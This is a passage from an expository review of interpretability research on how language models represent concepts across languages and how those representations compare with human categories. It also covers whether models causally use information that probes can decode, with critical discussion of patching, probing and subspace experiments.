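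They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. The averaged vectors also worked in a different task. When the researchers patched them into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, Llama 2 7B wrote definitions about as close to the real ones as when given the word itself, or slightly closer. Gemma 2 2B and Aya showed the same trend.

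Some of the gain in the translation result could come from copying, because the answer had to be in Chinese and one of the five averaged vectors came from the Chinese word. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, with 256 pairs of nouns and counted only complete translations as correct. For most language pairs, the model translated the patched concept at least as well as it translated the word without a patch. This was already true early in training. So the shared representation doesn't depend on including the answer's language in the average.

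Körner and colleagues also read the outputs and found that some of the apparent improvement was a change of word sense. The French "avocat" means both a lawyer and an avocado. The model translated it as "avocado" without a patch and as "attorney", the expected answer, with the averaged vector. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging removes the ambiguity. For the Spanish "mañana", the patch changed "morning" to "tomorrow", which is no better a translation. These cases weaken the evidence that higher accuracy after averaging reflects a cleaner version of the concept in the model. But accuracy should have collapsed if language and concept were inseparable, and it did not.

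The shared representation was less reliable for rare words. When the output language was English, patched translations were wrong more often for less frequent words, and for French and Spanish input, translations of the rarest words were worse with the patch than without it. Many errors were related words, such as "dress" for SKIRT, so even a failed patch often carried part of the meaning.

Both studies tested nouns, and Dumas and colleagues used only things one can picture. They suggest testing concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Their averaging test shows only that the shared part is enough to translate a word, so a vector could pass it and still carry associations specific to one language.

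### Two routes for copying

A concept should also be represented alike across different wordings in one language. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied this through copying in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, because a model can repeat a text either token by token or by carrying over what the words mean. They found that separate attention heads do each kind of copying. Token induction heads copy the exact next token, and concept induction heads copy a whole concept as a unit, which in this study means a word or name that may span several tokens.

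They looked for concept heads using words such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a string of random tokens, repeated the string, and recorded each head's output just before the word was due to appear again. They then patched that output into a prompt with other tokens in place of the original string and word. A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely, but a head that also makes "ax" more likely one step later is probably carrying the whole word. The heads that scored highest on this test tended to attend to the last token of a word, which is where models assemble words that the tokenizer has split. Token heads attended to the token they were about to copy.

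Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with its average output on random text. They gave Llama 2 7B a list of ten words and the beginning of a second list, which it had to complete with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the first list's words.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
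| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either change because either route is enough. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a whole sentence word for word, it paraphrased the sentence. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved a later phrase to another part of the sentence. Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient with a brain injury to read CANARY as "parrot".

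The paraphrases are good evidence that the model carries meaning separately from wording, because they preserved the meaning without the exact tokens. But the separation is incomplete in some models. In OLMo-2 7B, disabling concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling token heads also damaged translation and synonyms. Pythia's training data had about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its token and concept routes may still be partly fused.

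The concept heads also work across languages. Patching the outputs of 80 of them from a Spanish–Italian prompt about CHILD into a Japanese–Chinese prompt made Llama 2 7B produce the Chinese word for "child". Patching another set of heads, which carry information about the task (a "function vector"), could change the output language without changing the concept. This worked from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, but not from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese.

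### The concept lens

The concept heads also offer a way to separate meaning from the rest of a vector. Multiplying a vector by a head's value and output matrices gives the information that the head would copy from it. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama 2 7B. The result is a single matrix, the concept lens:

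L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Here Vₕ and Oₕ are the value and output matrices of head h. Applying the lens to a vector x gives Lx. A lens built from the toy head in the "bank" example would turn (3.46, 0.54, 1) into (3.46, 0.54, 0), which keeps the sense and removes the word's identity.

They tested the lens with an old idea about static embeddings, that the same relation between words should appear as the same difference between vectors. If Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to China, then Athens − Greece + China should land near Beijing. They ran the model on "She travelled to Athens" and the same phrase with each of the other places, took the vector at the last token in a chosen layer, and computed

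L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China).

The answer counted as correct if L(Beijing) was closer to the result than any other word in the task. On analogies of this kind, accuracy was 80% with the lens and 47% with the raw vectors. For capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when answering after five examples.

A lens made from all the model's attention heads was less accurate on most tasks, so the choice of heads matters. A token lens, made in the same way from the token heads, did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling. Plural verb forms such as "searches", whose endings mostly reflect grammatical agreement, worked only with the token lens.

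The concept lens doesn't need the whole vector either. As first built, it uses all 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B's vectors. Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 directions that the lens amplifies most and set the others to zero, and accuracy held up, so the meaning needed for these analogies fits in a sixteenth of the dimensions.

The lens is a fixed matrix made from the model's own weights, so it cannot add knowledge about Athens or Beijing. The raw vectors must already have contained what the arithmetic needed, mixed with information about spelling and grammar that interfered with it. This weakens the argument that a separate concept representation is needed because the model's ordinary vectors lack the meaning, though a separate representation might still make that meaning easier to use.

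These results come from one model, and the correct answer had to score higher than only the other words in the same task, not the whole vocabulary. The method also failed on many other relations. The model may not encode some of these, such as the relation between a national park and its location, as a simple difference.

### Shared features in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports a search for shared concepts in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes the model's processing in terms of features, which are units that a second network learns to pick out of the model's vectors. Each feature tends to be active on one kind of content. A concept in this work is a feature, or a group of them, that responds to the same content in several languages.

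They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then changed three parts of the process, one at a time:

- Replacing the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym of "small" in each language.
- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from English, made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language.
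- Replacing the features that detect the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer and left the rest alone.

This matches the separation of language and concept in Llama 2, and suggests that a relation such as "opposite" can also be shared across languages. But the synonym features changed the answer only at about four times their normal strength, so the result doesn't show how much the model relies on them at ordinary strength. The Golden Gate Bridge result has the same limitation.

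To see how common shared features are, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, then compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. The overlap was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. According to a summary by Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high.

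*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) warns that some overlap between languages may come from similar spelling or word forms. Such similarity can't explain the gain in Haiku, which was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

How much a model shares concepts across languages depends on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured the overlap between the concepts active in English sentences and those active in their Mandarin translations, then subtracted the overlap between mismatched sentences. The difference was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English, and higher in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

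### The pull of English

A representation that several languages share may still be closer to one of them. Dumas and colleagues report that Wendler and colleagues converted a model's intermediate vectors directly into words. For simple tasks in languages other than English, English words appeared before words in the target language. Researchers have interpreted this in two ways. The model may translate into English and work in English, or it may use shared concepts that are closest to English.

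Claude's features support the second reading. The features in its middle layers respond to several languages, but the study on the Transformer Circuits Thread found that they often have stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages. Output in other languages depends more on extra features that select the word in that language, so English acts as a default. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found shared processing, after which the final layers decode from a pivot language into the target language. Changing a few language features in those layers changed the output language.

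Experiments on EuroLLM also suggest that the model does not have to go through English. For Chinese and Russian output, Körner and colleagues found that vectors from an English copying task worked no better than an average over other languages that excluded English. If the model had to go through English, the English vectors should have worked better. But patching helped most when the output language was English, followed by Chinese and then Russian, which suggests that languages differ in how well they connect to the shared representation.

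The default language need not be English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which a Chinese version of Llama defaulted to Chinese. Martins and Dunn also found a preference between Spanish and Portuguese in Llama 3.2 1B. They used 70 sentences that are correct in both languages, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". The model's vectors for these sentences were closer to Portuguese in the earliest layers, but moved towards Spanish from layer 4.

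### Traces of language in every layer

Martins and Dunn argue that language remains a major part of the representation throughout the model. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the resulting sentence vectors were closest to the average vector for their own language. A classifier trained on more than 200 languages could also identify a sentence's language throughout the model.

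This rules out the idea that the middle layers discard the language, but it is compatible with a shared concept. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of sentences removes nearly everything about their content and leaves mainly what is typical of the language. If every vector were exactly a concept part plus a language part, as in the averaging test, sentences would still cluster by language as long as the language part was large enough. Testing whether the content is shared would require removing the language part and checking whether each sentence is closest to its own translation.

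The concepts themselves can also change with the languages a model learns. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models that differed only in their training text and random starting values. Some learned from English alone, and others from English and one of eight further languages. The researchers rotated the vectors of each pair of models to match as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared where 1,000 other English concepts lay along 50 contrasts, for example how far "wedding dress" lay towards red or towards white. The disagreement between models A and B on one contrast is

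D = average over concepts of |x_A · u_A − x_B · u_B|,

where x is the concept's vector and u is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other.

In all 32 comparisons, bilingual and English-only models disagreed more than English-only models trained from different starting values. The static embeddings hardly differed. On average, the disagreement was largest in the middle layers, where Claude's features are also most widely shared across languages. One plausible explanation is that a concept used for two languages picks up associations from both, which makes it less neutral.

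When the models saw equal amounts of English, the bilingual model trained for twice as long, and when they trained for equally long, it saw half as much English. Either difference might move concepts by itself, but neither readily explains why different second languages could push the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast.

If a model's vectors encode both meaning and language by default, designers could force it to keep only what the languages have in common. Some older translation systems did this with an interlingua, a layer meant to represent every language in the same way. Models that predict language-neutral sentence vectors follow a similar idea. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reviews studies that varied how much of a translation system its languages shared. In those studies, systems with fully shared representations did worse than systems that kept some components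 specific to each language.

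## How closely do the representations match human concepts?

A model that represents BOOK similarly in every language may still arrange its concepts differently from people. Two studies compared the arrangement in language models with human judgments about everyday things and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a structure close to the human one. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that models share people's broad categories but miss most of the structure within those categories.

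### Naming a thing from its description

Xu and colleagues treat a concept as the representation from which a model produces a word. They obtain it with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model names the thing described. The prompt contains some examples, each with a description, an arrow and a word, and ends with a new description and an arrow. After "Earth's natural satellite", the model should produce "moon". They take the vector at the final arrow, in the next-to-last layer, as the concept representation.

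This design avoids two problems with reading a vector at the word itself. Describing the animal removes the ambiguity of a word like "bat". And since the description comes first, a decoder has processed all of it by the time it reaches the arrow.

The main tests used Llama 3 70B and THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with definitions and pictures. The model named 79.51% of the objects correctly after one example and 89.45% after 24. When the researchers shuffled all the words in each description, accuracy fell only to 77.52%, so the model could usually name the object without the word order. On a broader set of 21,402 words, which included verbs and abstract nouns, its accuracy was 71.59%.

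In a further experiment, the researchers included the description of the object the model had to name among the examples, but paired it with a wrong label such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word, so it wasn't simply copying from the prompt.

They then used representational similarity analysis to see whether the examples in the prompt affected how the model arranged the objects. The arrangement's correlation with the one produced by 120 examples rose from 0.800 with one example to 0.970 with 24, then levelled off. With enough examples, it hardly mattered which ones the prompt contained.

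Xu and colleagues call this structure "context-independent". It is evidence that relations among concepts can stay the same when the context changes, which the experiments on context as a displacement left open. But the researchers changed only the examples, not the task or the description of each object. When they tried new descriptions, the model still named 83.00% of the objects, but that doesn't show that the similarities between objects stayed the same.

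### Similarities, categories and scales

Xu and colleagues compared the vectors, along with two older kinds of embedding, with several kinds of human judgment. The older embeddings were FastText, which has one static vector for each word, and DeConf, which has one for each dictionary sense.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText | DeConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
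| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices | 52.41% | 43.49% | 49.71% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 23 categories | 90.64% | 77.86% | 85.13% |

The similarity ratings come from SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that separates similarity from association (coffee and cups go together but aren't alike). BERT scored 0.581 on SimLex-999 when each word's vectors were averaged over many texts. On another set of ratings that measures association, FastText and Llama scored almost the same (0.753 and 0.755). So Llama's advantage is in telling similar things from things that only occur together.

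In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and choose the one that belongs least. *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Guessing is right a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues estimate that no method could match more than 67.67% of individual choices. The accuracy of Llama's vectors is therefore about 56% of the way from guessing to this ceiling, and that of the sense vectors is 48% of the way.

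Llama's vectors failed most often where people had chosen by colour, followed by texture and shape. People saw pictures while the model processed text, but this probably explains only part of the shortfall, because *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that people's similarity judgments about scenes are broadly alike for images and for text.

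The comparison with older embeddings also favours Llama because Llama received a description of each object, while FastText received only the word. A definition of a robin usually mentions that it is a bird, which makes it easier to group robins with other birds. Averaging the FastText vectors of all the words in the description would have been a fairer baseline.

Another test looked at finer distinctions. People had rated things on 52 scales, such as the size of animals, on which a whale is near the top and an ant near the bottom. For each scale, the researchers put the two extremes into the prompt as examples and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction:

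size direction = vector for whale − vector for ant

They then ranked the other animals by how far their vectors lay along this direction. Across the 52 scales, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817, and the weakest was for the age of clothing. The model's vectors can therefore reflect fine gradations, at least when the prompt indicates which scale matters.

### Sixty-seven models and three brains

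Xu and colleagues repeated the reverse-dictionary task with 66 other open models. Those that named more than 70% of the objects arranged them in similar ways, while those that named less than 50% differed from these and from each other. Models whose arrangements were closer to Llama 3 70B's tended to score higher on seven tests of language understanding and reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.831). But larger models with more training data tend to have both closer arrangements and higher scores, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Xu and colleagues also caution that a model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text, and only interventions can show whether it does.

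The brain data come from MRI scans of three people looking at pictures of 720 of the objects. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts its activity from Llama's vector for the object, then tested it on objects left out of the fitting. The predictions were significant across much of the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond to faces, places and bodies, and Llama's vectors explained considerably more of the activity than FastText's did.

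In the early visual areas, which handle simple visual properties, vectors derived from people's odd-one-out choices explained more of the brain activity than Llama's did. This matches the errors about colour and texture. Llama's vectors also predicted some activity there, but they could do so without encoding what things look like. Things of the same kind tend to look alike, so a vector that encodes only an object's kind will predict some of the brain's response to its appearance.

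### Categories and their best examples

Shani and colleagues treat a concept as a category, such as "bird" or "furniture", that has better and worse examples. They digitised three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

The researchers tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took each item's static embedding and its contextual embeddings from the sentence "This is a [item]", averaging over tokens when a word had more than one. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well the groups matched the categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

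The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, static embeddings that predate transformers, came close to the best layers of modern models. However, the static scores in an appendix table are all below 0.30, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The claim that every model beats chance is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

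For typicality, they compared each item's vector with the vector for the category's name. If "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, the model agrees with people. These are some of the rank correlations with human ratings:

| Embedding | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.442 | 0.349 | 0.437 |
| BERT-large, static | 0.378 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
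| BERT-large, best layer for categories | −0.120 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3 70B, static | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for categories | −0.108 | 0.023 | 0.050 |

Most decoders scored below 0.2 on typicality, and in BERT and Llama the layer that best separated the categories did worse on it than the static embeddings. Word2Vec learned only from text, so text alone can teach a model something about typicality. The highest score on the smallest dataset, about 0.53, came from the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match captions with pictures, but Word2Vec scored higher than CLIP on the other two datasets.

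The appendix describes the measure differently, as an item's similarity to the centre of its group rather than to the category's name. It also states that higher human scores mean less typical items, which would make a positive correlation a sign of disagreement. The main text treats positive correlations as agreement, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

### The compression score

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, and lose meaning as a result. Their score for a way of grouping n items is

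L = complexity + β × distortion,

where they set β to 1. Complexity is the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is:

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) × (sum over groups of m log₂ m),

where m is the number of items in a group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. A lower L means a better balance between having few groups and keeping each one tight.

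Suppose a model's vectors place four animals on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4 and trout at 5. The penguin might be near the trout because both appear in texts about the sea. People would group the three birds together, while k-means with two clusters would pair the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the trout.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
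| Robin, sparrow, penguin; trout (people) | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| Robin, sparrow; penguin, trout (k-means) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Shani and colleagues found that, by this measure, the human categories are less efficient than those of all the models. They concluded that people accept inefficient categories to preserve meaning.

The example shows why this doesn't follow. Distortion is measured with the model's vectors, and k-means looks for groups that minimize it, so human categories will nearly always do worse, whatever people's own representations are like. The penguin raises the distortion only because the model's vector for it is far from those of the other birds. A fair comparison would also score both groupings with vectors based on human similarity judgments, which might well give the human categories lower distortion.

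The data also don't show that compression reduces a model's understanding. Shani and colleagues compared L with scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, for 13 models and found no significant correlation (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). They take this as a sign that human inefficiency serves flexibility, but the comparison included no people and no measure of flexibility. It was also too small to detect a moderate relationship, since with 13 models a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.55 to be significant.

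They also suggest that understanding and generating language may require different architectures, because BERT-like models matched human categories better than much larger decoders. This advantage persisted among models with similar training data. But Word2Vec also did well even though it can't interpret sentences, so agreement with human categories is a poor measure of understanding.

### Why the verdicts differ

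The studies agree about broad categories, though the description helps in one study. They differ mainly on finer distinctions, where they used different vectors and tested them for different things.

The choice of layer matters because late layers help predict the next token. At the arrow in the reverse dictionary, that token begins the object's name, so a late layer should hold plenty of information about the object. At "robin" in "This is a robin.", the next token is a full stop, and predicting it requires less information about robins. This may be why Shani and colleagues found the best agreement in middle-to-late layers, with a decline in the final ones.

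The static embeddings of decoders have another disadvantage. Llama's tokenizer splits each item into 2.19 tokens on average, and the model has not combined these tokens before the first layer. Averaging the static vectors for "po" and "or" is unlikely to produce a good vector for "poor", whereas Word2Vec has a vector for the whole word. However, Shani and colleagues found no correlation between token counts and their results, so tokenization is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

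Shani and colleagues also compared whole vectors, in which spelling and grammar can hide relations between meanings, as the analogies with the concept lens showed. Xu and colleagues instead gave the model two extremes and looked along the direction between them. The weak typicality scores could therefore mean that the model lacks the information, or only that comparing whole vectors doesn't reveal it. One could find out by giving the model a very typical and a very atypical bird as examples and ranking the others along the direction between them, which neither study did.

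### Similarity judgments from the models themselves

Another way to compare models with people is to ask both the same questions. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models about the 1,854 objects in THINGS. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images.

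They converted the choices into vectors with a method that *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes. The method gives each object a vector with few entries above zero and adjusts the vectors until they predict the choices. It scores each pair of objects by multiplying the matching entries of their vectors and summing the results. The higher a pair's score, the more likely it is to be chosen as the most similar. For example, suppose the first entry stands for animals and the second for vehicles and other made things, with flamingo = (2, 0), suit = (0, 1) and car = (0, 2). The suit and the car score 2, and the other pairs score 0. Softmax converts these scores into a 79% chance that the flamingo is the odd one out.

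The resulting vectors had 66 dimensions, many of which people could name, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". They also corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with human ones. But the researchers built these vectors from the models' answers, so a concept here is a pattern in behaviour. The result shows that the models can judge similarity much as people do, not that their contextual embeddings have the same 66 dimensions.

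A model's arrangement of concepts may also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared tasks such as listing a thing's features and choosing the most similar of several words. People's answers implied much the same arrangement in each task, but the models' answers did not. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* suggests that this is because people have a stable core of meaning from their senses, while a transformer computes each word's vector from the surrounding text, so the word may have no meaning apart from its context.

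That explanation goes too far, because the residual stream starts from a static embedding that is the same in every text. Xu and colleagues' correlation of 0.970 is also evidence of a stable arrangement. But they changed only the examples within one task, so a different task might still produce a different arrangement.

### What people know from their senses

The errors about colour suggest that text leaves out part of what people know about things. A separate group, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), tested this with 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate the words on 18 dimensions, and compared these with existing human ratings. Seven dimensions were non-sensorimotor, including how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned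 actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth. For "flower", a model would have to rate how much people experience it by smell, or through actions of the torso.

The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no sign that the model agreed less in 16 of the 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor dimensions (four models on seven dimensions). The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, all of them involving GPT-4.

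There is a gap, but the paper's title overstates it for the best model, GPT-4. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. GPT-4 therefore partly recovers sensorimotor features, but whether that is enough for a word to refer to flowers is a separate question.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on dimensions closely related to vision. How strongly a dimension related to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. But the newer models also differed in other ways. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text alone, did about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be necessary for the improvement.

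### Abstract words in newer models

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract concepts such as justice, which might seem easier to learn from text because they can't be seen or touched. It repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever properties or situations an abstract word brought to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

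In the first experiment, researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and verbal association. For each kind, they correlated how often people gave it for each word with how often models did, then averaged the results. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably better.

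People in that experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations, which might have lowered the correlation. But the second experiment, which used different words and kinds of answer, gave nearly the same result (0.37, compared with 0.92 between people).

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words on named dimensions. The best model's correlation with human ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people, and larger models did better. Llama's vectors showed a similar contrast. They matched human ratings well on scales set up in the prompt, but similarity between whole vectors hardly reflected typicality. In two Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features that followed some of the dimensions, such as the social one. Steering the models along these features made them list more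 properties of the corresponding kind. The models therefore represent at least some of these dimensions, but they don't use them as people do when the prompt doesn't call for them.

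## Does the model use these representations when it answers?

A model can hold information that has no effect on its answers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found a clear case of this in BERT. A linear probe on the last layer's vectors could tell with 85.12% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers removed this information from the vectors, BERT's word predictions got no worse, with accuracy going from 94.00% to 94.21%.

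### Information that BERT keeps but doesn't need

For each property, Elazar and colleagues kept deleting the directions that a linear probe relied on until no new probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
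|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% (59.25%) | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Type of name | 93.53% (86.09%) | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Part of speech | 92.34% (31.76%) | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |

Probes could find both parts of speech and phrase starts in BERT's representations, but BERT's predictions depended heavily on parts of speech and not at all on phrase starts. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property changed BERT's predictions.

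BERT may still use phrase boundaries. In this test it could see the word it had to predict. When it had to guess a hidden word from context, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, slightly more than random removal did (57.46%). Removal in the middle layers had the largest effect, though small even there. BERT may use phrase boundaries partway through and then simply retain them. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

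Removing a property can also do too much damage, which makes the property look more important than it is. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with 45 fine-grained parts of speech. The original method deleted so many directions that accuracy fell to 14.6%, but deleting as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.86%. Two more precise methods, which delete only one direction for each part of speech, lowered accuracy to 65.39% and 70.96%, while random deletions of the same size had almost no effect. So BERT relies on parts of speech, but less than the first experiment suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries, but excess damage can't explain why removing those made nothing worse.

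*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar case in transformers that process nested brackets. Probes of the vectors could recover the nesting depth, distances within the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. Deleting the subspaces for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

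Removing information tests whether a model needs it. Barez and colleagues point out that patching instead tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. A recent study of a much larger model used both methods.

### Finding a shared subspace in Llama

The reverse-dictionary experiments showed that Llama arranges objects much as people do, but not that it uses this arrangement when it answers. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, using the same task, in which the model names an object from its description. In this paper, a concept is an object's position within one subspace of the vector at the final arrow.

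They first gave Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, up to 48 examples and then the description of an object. In each layer, they found the directions that covered 95% of the variation among the objects' vectors. These directions changed quickly from one layer to the next up to about layers 36–40, but overlapped heavily between layers after that.

They then looked for an arrangement of the objects that layers 38 to 79 have in common. Two layers can hold the same arrangement along different directions, so the method gives each layer its own projection. It looks for a table of coordinates G, with one row for each object, and a matrix Wₗ for each layer l that minimise

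sum over layers of ‖G − XₗWₗ‖²,

where Xₗ contains the objects' vectors in layer l, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If "moon" is close to "star" in G, projecting the vectors from any of these layers should also put them close together.

To decide how many dimensions to keep, the researchers shuffled the objects separately in each layer, which destroys any real agreement between layers, and repeated this 500 times. They kept the dimensions on which agreement between the real layers was stronger than in 95% of the shuffles. This left about 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions, or 14%. As in the earlier experiments, the arrangement depended less on which examples were chosen as their number grew to 24.

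### What happens when the subspace changes

Xu and colleagues split the vector at the final arrow into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, then changed one layer at a time. They compared each result with those from random subspaces of the same size, which had much weaker effects in Llama-3.1 70B.

| Change | Result with the shared subspace |
|---|---|
| Remove it | Log-probability of the correct word falls by more than 1 in the worst layers (44–45 and 77–78) |
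| Keep only the subspace | Almost no loss in most layers, some in the last few |
| Restore it after spoiling the examples' descriptions | Recovers 90.92%, near layer 40 |
| Restore it after spoiling the examples' words | Recovers 87.81%, near layer 40 |
| Restore it after spoiling the final description | Recovers 98.15%, near layer 42 |
| Carry a difference over from another set of examples | Shifts the log-odds by 17.13, near layer 44 |

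A fall of 1 in log-probability cuts the probability of the correct word to 37% of what it was. The subspace matters, but the model can often answer without it. Xu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model partly compensate. Because they changed only one layer at a time, later attention heads may have recovered the missing information from the description. Removing the subspace also did less harm when the prompt had more examples. They see this as part of a more robust reliance on the subspace, but it could equally mean that the model had more ways to answer without it.

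Keeping only the subspace gives a stronger result. Deleting the dimensions outside it, about 7,000 of the 8,192 in a middle layer, left the answer nearly unchanged, so those dimensions contributed little to this task at that position.

For the patching tests, the researchers spoiled one part of the prompt, for example by pairing the examples' words with the wrong descriptions. They then restored only the subspace from a run on the intact prompt. The recovery score is

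(log p after patching − log p when spoiled) / (log p when intact − log p when spoiled),

where p is the probability of the correct word. Because the score uses logarithms, it makes recovery look more complete than it is. If spoiling the prompt lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.001, a recovery of 90% would bring it back to only 0.41. Restoring the subspace still worked at layer 78 when the final description was the spoiled part (82.24%), but recovery fell sharply at layer 79, where the model is probably turning the concept into a particular output token.

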